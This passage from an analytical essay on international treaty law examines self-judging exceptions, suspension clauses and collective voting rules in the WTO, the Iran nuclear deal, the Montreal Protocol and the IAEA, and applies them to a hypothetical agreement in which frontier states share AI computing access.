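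Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025) reprint the main reasoning in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*. The panel asked whether the phrase "which it considers" in Article XXI applies only to the word "necessary", or also to "essential security interests", or even to the list of permitted circumstances, such as war. It rejected the widest reading because the list exists to limit the state's discretion, and it could not do that if the state could decide for itself that an emergency existed.

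The panel therefore decided for itself whether there was an emergency in relations between Russia and Ukraine. It found that there was, partly because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict by December 2016. Russia could then define its own security interests and judge what was necessary to protect them, provided it did so in good faith. It had to describe the interests well enough to show they were genuine, and the restrictions had to meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as a way of protecting them.

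Russia met this test with little effort. It declined to describe the emergency directly and instead asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country. The panel called Russia's explanation "minimally satisfactory", given how obvious the conflict was. It added that a state in a situation further removed from war would have to explain itself in more detail. If judges treated an AI agreement the same way, a restrained party would need to say little after a frontier state publicly ended all access, but much more about a 5% shortfall.

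A later panel showed that a government can fail the plausibility test. Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Qatar and refused to apply criminal penalties to a pirate broadcaster that copied a Qatari channel. In 2020 the panel accepted that there was an emergency but could not see how prosecuting the pirate would bring any Saudi body into contact with Qataris. Saudi Arabia appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer had enough members to hear cases, so the ruling never took legal effect.

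### The United States refuses review

The United States told the *Russia* panel that the dispute was "non-justiciable", meaning that a panel had no legal standard by which to judge it. Its negotiators had been more cautious in 1947, when the Dutch delegate asked what the proposed security exception meant. The American delegate replied that it could not be so broad that countries would impose commercial measures under the guise of security.

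In 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on imported steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each filed a complaint at the WTO. In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against the United States in all four cases. They found that the conditions it cited, including excess production capacity around the world, were not serious enough to be an emergency in international relations. The Biden administration, which had kept the tariffs, rejected the rulings and said it would not remove the tariffs in response. It repeated the long-standing American position that the WTO has no authority to review a member's national security decisions. In January 2023 it appealed to the same defunct Appellate Body, which prevented the rulings from taking effect.

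These cases support Schill and Briese's reading of the law, since the panels took jurisdiction and applied limits. They also show that a powerful state can lose a case and carry on as before. China, the European Union and several others imposed tariffs on American goods in 2018, before the panels had ruled. The United States then asked WTO panels to review that retaliation, although it said that no panel could review the tariffs that had provoked it. In 2023 a panel found that China's retaliation had also broken WTO rules.

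The United States had already learned that other states can use its self-judging clauses against it. In 1946 it accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction, except over domestic matters "as determined by the United States". After Bulgaria shot down an Israeli airliner carrying Americans in 1955, the United States sued. Bulgaria answered that jurisdiction was reciprocal, so it could use the American exception and declare the incident a domestic matter. The United States first argued that Bulgaria could not do this arbitrarily. In 1960 it concluded that even an arbitrary decision would remove the Court's jurisdiction, and it dropped the case.

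Eichberger (2024), in *Self-judgment in international law*, describes the history as a contest in which courts claim more power to review and some states respond by drafting stronger clauses. For example, under a footnote to the security exception in a 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru, if a party invokes the exception in arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". Schill and Briese accept that such wording bars review, because both states agreed to it.

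A frontier state might demand the same wording in an AI agreement, since advanced chips have military uses. If it could withhold computing access whenever it considered this necessary for its security, it could deliver only 40% of what it had promised without breaking the treaty. The restrained parties would then have no breach to complain about, no matter who judged compliance.

### Iran's reductions under paragraph 36

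Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under paragraph 36 of the deal, a side that thinks the other has failed to perform first takes its complaint to a joint commission of the participants, which has 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both then have another 15 days, and the commission has five days to consider the board's non-binding opinion. If the complaining state is still dissatisfied and "deems" the problem to be significant non-performance, it may stop performing some or all of its own commitments.

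The procedure gives the accused side no veto. If the accused side blocks a solution, the complaint remains unresolved and the complaining state may act. The accused side also cannot delay matters alone, because the participants can extend the deadlines only by consensus.

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions in two stages by November. Iran kept to its limits for a year. On 8 May 2019 it announced that, under paragraphs 26 and 36, it would begin to reduce its commitments. Paragraph 26 records Iran's statement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing. Iran gave the remaining participants 60 days to restore its oil sales and banking links before it went further.

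| Date | Limit that Iran stopped observing | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Stockpiles of 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and 130 tonnes of heavy water | France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the EU rejected any ultimatum; the United States sanctioned Iran's metals trade |
| July 2019 | Enrichment of uranium to no more than 3.67% | The Europeans asked Iran to reverse the step; the joint commission met without a solution |
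| September 2019 | Restrictions on centrifuge research and development | French talks on a credit line of about $15 billion produced no agreement |
| November 2019 | The ban on enrichment at the underground Fordow plant | The three European states warned that they might use the dispute procedure themselves |
| January 2020 | The cap on the number of centrifuges in operation | The three European states filed their own complaint under paragraph 36 |

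Iran used the paragraph much as a careful drafter might have hoped. It announced each step in advance, kept admitting inspectors and said that it would return to full compliance if the benefits returned. Nobody could seriously dispute the American withdrawal, because the president had announced it on television and his government had published the sanctions.

The participants still disagreed about whether Iran had the right to act. In January 2020 the European states said that Iran had never started the dispute procedure and had no legal grounds for its reductions. Iran answered that it had invoked and exhausted the procedure in 2018. Under paragraph 36, Iran could decide whether the failure was serious but not whether Iran itself had followed the required steps, and the deal gave no court the power to settle that second question.

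Iran got back very little. In January 2019, France, Germany and the United Kingdom had set up a company, INSTEX, to handle trade without using dollars. It completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. In February 2022 the United States restored a waiver that let foreign companies work on certain Iranian civil nuclear projects, but the main oil and banking sanctions stayed. Iran's oil exports partly recovered, mostly because Chinese buyers ignored the sanctions.

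The pressure fell largely on states that could not give Iran what it wanted. European governments could promise trade, but they could not make their banks and companies risk American penalties. The United States, which had caused the loss, had left the deal and wanted Iran to accept tighter limits. Iran's later steps may have made Washington more eager to negotiate. Talks on an American return began in April 2021, but they also followed a change of American president, and they failed the next year.

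Meanwhile Iran had moved well beyond its first, limited steps. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% typical of weapons, and had stopped applying some inspection measures. Iran could dilute its uranium, but its engineers would keep what they had learned about advanced centrifuges. The European states finally used a separate procedure to bring back UN sanctions in 2025.

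### Indonesia's influenza samples

Indonesia pressured better-placed states without a suspension clause to invoke. Since 1952 countries had sent influenza samples to laboratories linked to the World Health Organization (WHO), which used them to track the virus and select strains for vaccines. By early 2007 Indonesia had more recorded human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without Indonesia's permission. Indonesia expected that it could not afford such vaccines in a pandemic, and it stopped sending samples.

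Indonesia claimed sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory, citing the Convention on Biological Diversity. Critics replied that the International Health Regulations required countries to share what others needed to assess a threat. The regulations clearly covered information, but governments disagreed about whether they covered physical samples. Indonesia could therefore argue that it had never owed the samples, without having to show that anyone had committed a breach.

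Indonesia agreed in March 2007 to resume sharing but sent only a few samples afterwards. This put everyone at risk, including poor countries with the same complaint, because scientists had less material with which to detect dangerous mutations and prepare vaccines. But Indonesia's refusal also led governments to negotiate. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's members vote, began work on new terms in May 2007 and adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

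The framework asks countries to share samples quickly and links this sharing to benefits. Manufacturers that receive material from the network sign contracts with WHO. A vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced or reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay annual contributions that together equal half of its running costs. The framework is not a treaty, but the contracts are binding and provide for arbitration.

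Indonesia did better than Iran for reasons beyond the justice of its claim. It held samples that other countries could not easily replace, and it asked for new rules that many governments wanted. The H1N1 pandemic of 2009 also made its argument easier to believe, because rich countries bought up most of the early vaccine supply. The new terms still took four years, and they did not give countries a right to withhold samples if manufacturers failed to deliver.

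The World Health Assembly adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Article 12 calls for sharing samples and genetic sequence data and, "on an equal footing", the benefits. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers are to aim to provide WHO with 20% of their production, at least half of it as a donation. The article gives a country no right to withhold samples if these supplies fail to arrive. The assembly left the detailed terms to an annex to be negotiated later, so a country in Indonesia's position would have such a right only if the annex granted it.

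### Speed, leverage and pretext

A clause modelled on paragraph 36 would let a restrained party act about five weeks after it complained. Ukraine waited more than two and a half years for a WTO report, and Djibouti waited almost as long for its judgment. A developer can build a frontier data centre in around four months, so a remedy that takes years would let the frontier state use the withheld chips for several generations of AI models. In the 60-party example, the five frontier states and the 15 that depend on them also could not use a vote to stop the suspension.

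Acting quickly does not guarantee a restrained party leverage. Even if it had the data centres to make its threat credible, the frontier state might respond as the United States did to Iran and add pressure instead of restoring access. A restrained party without data centres would have even less to bargain with than Indonesia, unless the frontier states needed something else from it, such as minerals or electricity. Self-judging clauses therefore help most when the restrained party is already strong.

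Some evidence suggests that states use such clauses with restraint. A 1958 convention lets countries refuse to enforce a foreign arbitration award if their own authorities find that it conflicts with public policy. Schill and Briese report that such refusals are rare and that most national courts interpret public policy narrowly. The *Russia* panel noted that governments had mostly invoked Article XXI during armed conflicts and acute crises.

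That record may be a poor guide to AI. National courts usually want arbitration to work, and a government that abuses a trade exception gains a tariff that it can later remove. A government that falsely claims that a delivery was missed, so that it can complete one large training run, may need to abuse the clause only once. The metal tariffs also show that a major power can end decades of restraint when it sees enough advantage in doing so.

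Retaliation is harder to contain when both sides can judge for themselves. Suppose the frontier state delivers only 40% of what it promised, and a restrained party lifts its limits in response. The frontier state could treat that as a serious failure to perform and cut off the remaining 40%, and other restrained parties might then retaliate. Each government could believe it was answering someone else's breach, and none would have to establish who broke the agreement first.

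Disputes over facts would make this worse. Iran could point to published sanctions, but a restrained party would have to argue about server logs, unused hours and security conditions. It would help to require the suspending state to publish detailed reasons, and to make its right to suspend depend on doing so. The treaty between Djibouti and France required reasons but did not make the exception depend on them, so France could ignore the duty and still keep its exception.

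Negotiators do not have to give the complaining state the whole decision. The *Russia* panel read Article XXI as letting a state judge whether its measures are necessary, while leaving the existence of an emergency open to outside review. An AI agreement could similarly let a restrained party judge how serious a shortfall is but require the size of the shortfall to be determined objectively. A party that had received 98% of its hours could not claim to have received half, and a frontier state that had delivered 40% could not block a suspension by insisting that 40% was enough. The parties would still need someone they trusted to count the hours.

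## How does the Montreal Protocol decide that promised aid has fallen short?

Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country that cannot meet its limits because promised aid has not arrived can file a complaint on its own, which temporarily protects it from penalties. Only the parties together can decide how to respond, and the countries that owe the aid have a vote.

Governments agreed the Protocol in 1987 to cut the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay compliance by ten years. Since a 1990 amendment, the other parties have financed a Multilateral Fund to pay their "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. The other parties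 are mostly developed countries, but they include Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

Unlike the proposed AI bargain, the Montreal Protocol left developed countries no general right to use CFCs, and they had to give them up before developing countries did. But they kept the wealth that CFCs had helped create and most of the expertise in making substitutes. Developing countries accepted limits that developed countries had not faced at the same stage of growth, and they wanted money and technology in return.

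### From notice to decision

Under paragraph 5 of *Article 5*, as published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), developing countries' capacity to comply with the Protocol, and their actual compliance, "will depend upon" the effective delivery of money (Article 10) and technology (Article 10A). The Convention on Biological Diversity has almost the same sentence, but the Protocol adds a procedure that the Convention lacks.

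Paragraph 6 lets a developing country notify the secretariat in writing, at any time, that it cannot meet some or all of its limits. The country must state that it has taken "all practicable steps" and that the cause is the parties' inadequate implementation of Articles 10 and 10A. The secretariat must immediately send a copy to all parties. The parties must consider the matter at their next Meeting, normally held once a year, and "shall decide upon appropriate action to be taken".

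Nobody checks the notice before it takes effect. The Meeting can examine it later, and a country that had left a Fund grant unspent would find it hard to show that it had taken "all practicable steps". But the Protocol does not define that phrase, and paragraph 6 does not require the country to attach evidence.

The country also doesn't have to prove that a particular government broke a promise. It complains of "inadequate implementation", which could be true even if every donor had a good excuse. With this wording in the 60-party AI agreement, the restrained parties wouldn't have to argue about whether a chip shortage excused the frontier state. But that state could then defend itself by saying that 88% of all promised access had arrived and that this was adequate.

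The word "unable" would cause more trouble in an AI agreement. A shortage of aid can make it impossible for a country to comply with the Protocol, because replacing CFCs takes money, but refraining from training an AI model takes none. A restrained party could keep to its limits even if all five frontier states delivered nothing, so a copy of paragraph 6 would never help it. The drafters would have to let a party complain that it had not received its benefits, whether or not it could comply without them. That would remove one safeguard against pretextual claims, because a developing country can truthfully send a notice under the Protocol only if it is in real difficulty.

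Under paragraph 7, nobody may invoke the non-compliance procedure against the notifying country between its notice and the Meeting at which the parties are to decide on action. In that procedure, an Implementation Committee of ten governments examines a country's record and makes recommendations to the Meeting. The Meeting may then offer help, issue a caution, or suspend the country's rights under the Protocol, including rights to trade and to receive money from the Fund (Werksman 1996, *Compliance and Transition*).

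This protection is narrower than a suspension because the country's limits stay in force. If it uses too many CFCs after sending its notice, it still violates the Protocol. The protection covers the limits on chemicals but not the separate duty to report data. Other states can also still use the ozone treaties' ordinary procedure for settling disputes, although that matters little in practice. According to *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor 1996), states had never used such a procedure under any multilateral environmental agreement.

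A country that sent its notice a week after an annual Meeting would be protected for almost a year based only on its own claim. Under the Montreal Protocol, a false claim would release some extra tonnes of CFCs, which is harmful but limited. Under an AI agreement, a country could use a year of protection to build a frontier data centre and complete a training run.

### Counting the votes

Under paragraph 9 of Article 5, these decisions follow the voting rule in paragraph 9 of UNEP's *Article 10*. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting.

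UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) lists 151 of the Protocol's 198 parties as attending. They were 114 developing countries, 36 developed states and the European Union, which has no extra vote when its member states cast their own. If all 150 states had voted on a complaint about aid, the thresholds would have been as follows.

| Requirement | Votes needed to pass | Votes enough to block |
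|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all 150 states | 100 | 51 |
| Majority of the 114 developing countries | 58 | 57 |
| Majority of the 36 developed states | 19 | 18 |

Half of the developed states, or 12% of the states voting, could therefore defeat a proposal that the other 132 states supported. The 21 EU members present could have done this alone, while the United States and Japan would have needed 16 others to join them.

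The blocking states would at least have to vote against the proposal openly. In United Nations practice, states that abstain do not count as voting, so abstentions by developed states lower the number of votes needed for a majority in their group. If ten of the 36 developed states abstained, 14 votes in favour would be enough.

Donors have a reasonable argument for this rule. The 114 developing countries could reach two-thirds of the vote by themselves, so without the separate majorities they could find that aid was inadequate and increase what donors must pay. The rule also protects developing countries, since developed countries cannot change the Fund's policies against the wishes of most recipients.

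The voting rule is less even-handed when the complaint is about missing aid, because the donors are then judging their own performance. Article 10 does not stop a country that has not paid from voting. Victor notes that the Implementation Committee has a stricter rule, under which a party involved in a case may not help draft or adopt the recommendations on it. The Meeting could hardly apply that rule to a shortfall in the whole Fund, since it might exclude every donor. The rule would be easier to apply in the 60-party example, where only one identifiable state fell short.

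### If the Meeting cannot decide

Suppose a developing country sends a notice and 18 developed states then vote down every proposal for relief. Paragraph 7 does not clearly cover this case, and it has two plausible readings on what happens to the country's protection from the non-compliance procedure.

The complaining state's protection may end with the Meeting even if the parties deadlock. Paragraph 6 sends the complaint to the parties' "next Meeting", so that is the Meeting at which they are to decide, whether or not they do. Protection continues "for a further period" only if the Meeting so decides, and the states that blocked relief could also block an extension, because both need the same double majority.

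Alternatively, the protection may last until a Meeting does decide. The parties "shall decide upon appropriate action", so if a Meeting ends without a decision, they have not yet done their duty and the matter is still open. It would be strange if donors could end a country's protection by failing to do what the Protocol requires of them. On this view, the "further period" still has a purpose, because the Meeting might approve more money and extend the protection for the two or three years that a country needs to spend it.

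The first reading seems closer to the treaty's text, which extends the protection only if the Meeting decides to extend it. The second makes better sense of the bargain, and a lawyer for the notifying country could reasonably argue for it. No Meeting is known to have had to choose between them.

Duval (1999), in *The Future of the Montreal Protocol*, takes a more generous view than either, writing that the non-compliance procedure will not apply to developing countries whose failure results from inadequate aid. That would make the shield a permanent defence, which goes further than paragraph 7. She also considers the notice the best option for developing countries, since it lets them stay in the treaty while compelling the developed countries to address the funding problem. A notice can compel developed countries to discuss the problem, but they can still vote against a solution.

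Even if the shield lapsed, the country might escape punishment. The Implementation Committee can only recommend measures, so any penalty would need a decision by the Meeting, where developing countries would have about three-quarters of the votes. If the Meeting deadlocked, the country would probably keep exceeding its limits without penalty, and the missing money still wouldn't arrive. That would be bad for the ozone layer, but a similar deadlock under an AI agreement would be worse, because the parties would be unable to stop extra training they hadn't approved.

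### How the wording came about

The 1987 Protocol referred to aid only in general terms and created no fund. India and China stayed out of it. By March 1990 developing countries were asking for a much stronger link between aid and compliance. Under their proposals, included in the draft in UNEP's *Report of the First Session of the Third Meeting*, developing countries' obligation to meet the limits would have been "subject to" the transfer of technology and money. The report attributes the proposals to developing countries in general and doesn't name India.

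This draft did not provide for notice, a decision by the Meeting or protection from the non-compliance procedure. Presumably, a country's obligation would have ended if aid failed to arrive, and each country would have judged for itself whether the aid had arrived. The whole article was in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark text they have not agreed on. The developing countries also wanted technology on a "preferential and non-commercial basis" and a trust fund to cover their extra costs in full.

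The parties also had not settled the voting rule for tightening the limits. The 1987 text required a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of all consumption of the chemicals, which gave the biggest users extra weight. One of the two alternatives in the March draft added a requirement that two-thirds of the developing countries agree, and the other dropped the consumption test. The parties finally replaced that test with separate majorities of the developing countries and of the other parties, and they used the same formula for decisions about aid.

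The procedure had appeared by late June in UNEP's *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties Regarding Transfer of Technology* (1990), a proposal by its executive director, Mostafa Tolba. The proposal is dated 28 June, the second day of a three-day meeting in London. Paragraph 5 still offered "be subject to" and "depend upon" as bracketed alternatives, but the paragraphs on the notice, the shield and the voting rule had no brackets. The parties adopted "depend upon" the next day.

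"Subject to" would clearly have made aid a legal condition, whereas "depend upon" is as ambiguous here as in the Convention on Biological Diversity. A day before the negotiations ended, the negotiators had agreed on the text for handling a complaint but still disagreed about how a justified complaint would affect the obligation itself.

The developing countries may have given up "subject to" in exchange for a guaranteed hearing and temporary protection. The order of the drafts is consistent with such a trade but does not prove it, because Tolba wrote the June text and may have left out brackets that some governments would have added.

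His draft sent complaints to the "next regular Meeting", but the parties later dropped the word "regular". An extraordinary meeting, called at short notice for some other purpose, might therefore count. That could give a country a quicker hearing, but on the stricter reading of paragraph 7 it could also end its protection months early.

The parties adopted the amendment by consensus on 29 June. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records the reactions of India and China, which attended without a vote because neither had joined the Protocol. India's representative said the original Protocol had discriminated against developing countries, but the new text met many of their concerns and she would recommend it to her government. China's representative spoke of useful progress and said he would recommend ratification. Neither statement mentions the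 notification procedure.

India and China had bargaining power because they had not yet joined the Protocol. Tolba told the meeting that two of the countries yet to join held over a third of the world's people, and that the Protocol could not be meaningful without incentives for such countries. Once they had joined, India and China could no longer withhold membership to get better terms, and had to rely on the procedure or threaten to leave.

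### The arrears of the 1990s

The Fund soon ran short. Developed countries had pledged $393 million for 1991–1994, but according to Duval the Fund had received only $216 million, or 55%, by October 1994. That is not far above the 40% that the frontier state delivers in the AI example. The Fund had paid out only $25 million of what it received. The official explanations were late contributions and administrative trouble in approving projects. India threatened to leave the Protocol unless developed countries honoured their commitments.

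Duval holds that contributions are a legal obligation, and the text supports her, although the United States argued otherwise. Under Article 10, contributions from developed countries "shall" finance the Fund, while contributions from other parties "shall be encouraged". The second phrase would have no purpose if developed countries were also free to pay nothing. The developed countries had also accepted the United Nations scale of assessments, a formula for dividing costs among states, as the basis for their shares.

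This dispute had already weakened the enforcement rules. At their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, the parties considered a list of possible forms of non-compliance, including failure to pay into the Fund. They did not adopt it, and Duval reports that disagreement over the status of contributions was a primary reason. They did adopt a list of measures for dealing with non-compliance, including possible penalties, but had not agreed that a donor in arrears could face them.

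Victor adds that the United States at first proposed an elaborate non-compliance procedure. From 1990 it became less supportive, partly because it did not want a procedure that could find it in breach of the agreement on the Fund. He describes the legal status of contributions as deliberately vague. Most donors considered them binding and the United States considered them voluntary, but none wanted to raise the question formally for fear that the arrangement would collapse. Payment into the Fund was the only significant commitment under the Protocol that had never been on the Implementation Committee's agenda.

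On paper, Article 5(6) avoids this dispute. A developing country has to show that the financial mechanism as a whole was inadequate and that this left it unable to comply, but it doesn't have to show that the United States owed anything. In 1994 the figures would have been strong evidence that the mechanism was inadequate.

Most of the money came in later. Duval puts payments for 1991–1995 at about 88%, but Victor reports $119 million outstanding, or 22% of the agreed total. Half of that was due from Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, whose economies had collapsed. All the major contributors had paid their shares, and among the wealthy democracies only Italy and Portugal had persistently failed to pay. India could reasonably have suspected bad faith in October 1994, but by early 1996 much of the unpaid money was due from countries that were themselves asking for help.

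The parties acted faster against recipients than against donors. In 1994 they decided to cut off Multilateral Fund money for developing countries that had been given help and time to report their baseline use of ozone-depleting chemicals but had not done so. Mauritania still had not reported, so the Implementation Committee recommended withdrawing the status that entitled it to aid. Mauritania sent the figures within days. Donors that failed to pay faced no comparable threat, although a developing country's compliance could depend on their payments.

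### Russia's case in 1995

Russia, the best-known country to ask for relief under the Protocol, could not use Article 5(6) because it had inherited the Soviet Union's position as a developed party. It therefore had to phase out the main chemicals by 1 January 1996 and pay into the Fund, to which it owed more than $54 million by April 1996.

| | Notice under Article 5(6) | Russia in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
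| Position of the country | Eligible for Fund aid | Contributor to the Fund |
| Reason for failure | Inadequate aid and technology | Economic and political collapse |
| First body to examine it | Meeting of the Parties | Implementation Committee |
| Protection while it waits | No non-compliance proceedings | None |

Russia warned the parties in October 1994 that it would miss the deadline. In May 1995 it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in a statement asking for relief, and it sought up to five more years. The Implementation Committee treated the statement as an admission under the non-compliance procedure, which allows a party to report its own failure. Werksman calls this a bold step, because Russia had not described its statement that way. However, Russia did not object strongly and took part in the committee's meetings.

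Russia's legal arguments had little effect. It pointed out that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the Protocol, although Russia had ratified the 1990 amendment itself. It also called the Soviet collapse a case of *force majeure*, an overwhelming event that excuses a state from performing. Werksman thinks Russia used these arguments mainly to win sympathy, since nobody examined them in detail.

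In December 1995 the Meeting largely adopted the committee's recommendations over Russia's objections. It restricted Russian exports of the chemicals and recommended international funding for the phase-out. It refused a formal extension but accepted that the phase-out would be gradual and run well past the deadline. The money came from the Global Environment Facility, a separate fund connected with the World Bank and UN agencies, and depended on the committee approving Russia's plan. In return for aid and, in effect, extra time, Russia had to accept supervision and trade limits.

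Victor notes that, unusually, the parties recorded the decision as a consensus even though Russia dissented. The Meeting was willing to override one large country that had admitted it could not comply, but that is weak evidence of how it would treat a complaint against the main donors, who could vote down a proposal they disliked.

### Has any country sent a notice?

There is no known example of an Article 5(6) notice. Victor studied the Implementation Committee's first twelve meetings, up to December 1995, and reports none. Duval, writing in 1999, discusses the procedure as something developing countries could use but gives no case in which one had. A notice may still exist, because notices go to the Meeting and not to the committee, and a country could have sent one later. A thorough search would have to cover the committee's records and all the parties' decisions, which UNEP's *Handbook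 for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* collects up to the end of 2002.

If nobody has used the procedure, timing explains much of why it went unused in the 1990s. Developing countries had a ten-year delay, so in 1994 they faced few limits that a lack of money could make them miss. The Fund was therefore at its weakest when these countries had the least need for a notice to excuse missed limits. India could complain that donors were not paying, but it could not easily claim to be unable to meet limits that had not yet begun.

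By the time the limits started to bind in 1999, the Fund was working better. Its executive committee has seven members from each group, so developing countries can press for money there without declaring that they are about to break the treaty. They can also bargain each time the parties agree on a new budget, for which experts estimate the Fund's needs. A country that can get its project approved this way has little reason to send a notice.

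It is harder to show that the procedure deterred donors from underpaying. Donors may have paid partly because they feared a formal complaint, so the procedure could have worked without being used. Victor warns that an unused procedure can be completely effective or completely useless, and that its record alone isn't enough to tell which. But when India wanted to frighten donors in 1994, it threatened to leave the Protocol. That suggests it saw leaving as the stronger threat, even though it would have been slow and expensive. According to Duval, a party had to wait four years before it could give a year's notice, and it then faced bans on trade in the chemicals and in products containing them.

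The remedy is also weak. A notice protects the country only until the next Meeting, and anything more needs votes from the states that would have to pay. A developing country might reasonably decide that this is not worth the embarrassment of announcing that it can't comply. For the years since 1999, the most likely explanation seems to be that the Fund mostly delivered, and that the weak remedy further discouraged countries from giving notice. Neither explanation would help an AI negotiator much in predicting how the procedure would perform if the leading powers withheld 60% of what they owed and intended to keep doing so.

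### Eight months without agreement on a committee

The Protocol's parties usually decide by consensus, so the double majority matters mainly as a threat. Consensus can fail even on a minor matter. UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) records that governments meeting in Nairobi from 3 to 7 November 2025 could not agree on who should sit on the Implementation Committee in 2026.

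The dispute was over which countries belong to the Eastern European group. UNEP's *Summary of background information on membership* (2026) explains that five regional groups each nominate two of the Implementation Committee's ten members, and that five seats come up for election every year. The groups are informal and choose their own members, and the secretariat keeps no membership list. Some Central Asian countries had represented the Eastern European group in other posts between 2005 and 2015, but none had ever sat on the committee. Uzbekistan nominated itself, and Azerbaijan was also in contention.

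The parties authorised an extraordinary meeting instead of forcing a vote. It took place in Bangkok on 14 July 2026, after the groups had settled their candidates in private. Armenia announced that the Eastern European states had agreed on Azerbaijan, and Uzbekistan said that it had withdrawn in a spirit of compromise. The meeting, which ran from 11.10 a.m. to noon, elected Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Kenya, Lebanon and Norway by acclamation.

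This dispute would not have stopped the secretariat from passing on an Article 5(6) notice, because the committee that hears ordinary non-compliance cases has no formal role in that procedure. But it delayed the election of half the committee's members, even though the disagreement was within one regional group and no money was at stake. A complaint that donors had underpaid would divide the parties much more deeply. A country that had sent such a notice just after the Nairobi meeting might also have had to argue about whether the 50-minute session in Bangkok counted as the "next Meeting", and so whether its protection had already expired.

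## Who can block a collective finding, and can the vote be reversed?

A collective determination is a finding made by a treaty's parties, or by a body acting for them, rather than by the complaining state alone. It makes a false complaint harder to use, but it also lets other states block a true one. Donors under the Montreal Protocol can block a complaint if half of the developed states vote against it. The nuclear powers don't need a vote to avoid a finding, because nobody has the job of judging whether they have kept their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

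### A board for one side of the bargain

On 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations (UN Geneva, 2025). It was the first such finding against Iran in 20 years (Michigan Public, *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility*, 2025). The United States, Britain, France and Germany submitted the resolution, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. The Board cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several sites.

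The Board has 35 member governments and decides most questions by a simple majority of the votes cast for or against. In June 2025, 12 votes would have been enough to pass the finding. No member has a veto, so the finding passed even though two nuclear powers opposed it. Iran could not block it either, but called the resolution political and announced a new enrichment plant.

No board votes on whether states have met the disarmament duty in Article VI of the NPT. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sought a ruling from the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and of those three only Britain belongs to the NPT. In 2016 the judges split eight to eight on the British case, and the president used his casting vote to dismiss it. The Court held that the two countries had no legal dispute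 when the Marshall Islands sued, so it did not examine the disarmament duty.

The NPT's review conferences are the only regular occasion for judging the nuclear powers, and they decide by consensus. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and May 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected wording on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia rejected wording on a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops had occupied. The 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran.

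Each of these quarrels blocked the whole final document, including its passages on disarmament, though none was mainly about disarmament. A nuclear power can therefore escape criticism under Article VI without voting against it. Disarmament was still in dispute six months after the 2026 conference, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava 2026). Agreement wouldn't necessarily have produced a judgment either. In 2010, the last time the parties agreed on a final document, they adopted a plan for future steps but left the review of past performance to the conference president, who issued it on his own responsibility.

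Negotiators could accidentally copy this imbalance into an AI agreement. They might create an inspectorate for training runs and a board to vote on its reports, but leave complaints about undelivered computing access to a conference that meets every few years. In the 60-party example, a restrained party that trained too large a model could then lose a vote within weeks, while the frontier state that delivered 40% of its promised computing access could never lose one.

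No state can veto a finding by the IAEA Board, but any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto Council action on it. In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the Council. Gulf News called the move symbolic because Russia and China were ready to block new sanctions there. The Council's five permanent members are also the five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. A restrained party that one of them supports may still avoid a penalty after the Board finds against it.

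### Reversed consensus at the World Trade Organization

Under a reversed decision rule, a finding or measure takes effect unless the parties vote to stop it. Governments adopted this rule for trade disputes because GATT rulings before 1995 needed the members' consensus to have legal force, which let a government that lost a case block the ruling.

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* keeps consensus as the general rule. All WTO members sit on the Dispute Settlement Body, and a proposal there fails if any member present formally objects. But at four points in a dispute, the Understanding reverses the rule, and a proposal passes unless every member present agrees to reject it.

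| Step | What happens unless all members object | When |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a case | The members set up a panel, normally of three people | By the second meeting that considers the request |
| Panel report | The members adopt the report, unless one side appeals | Within 60 days of its circulation |
| Appeal report | The members adopt the report, and both sides must accept it | Within 30 days of its circulation |
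| Retaliation | The members authorise the winner to suspend trade concessions | Within 30 days after the loser's time to comply runs out |

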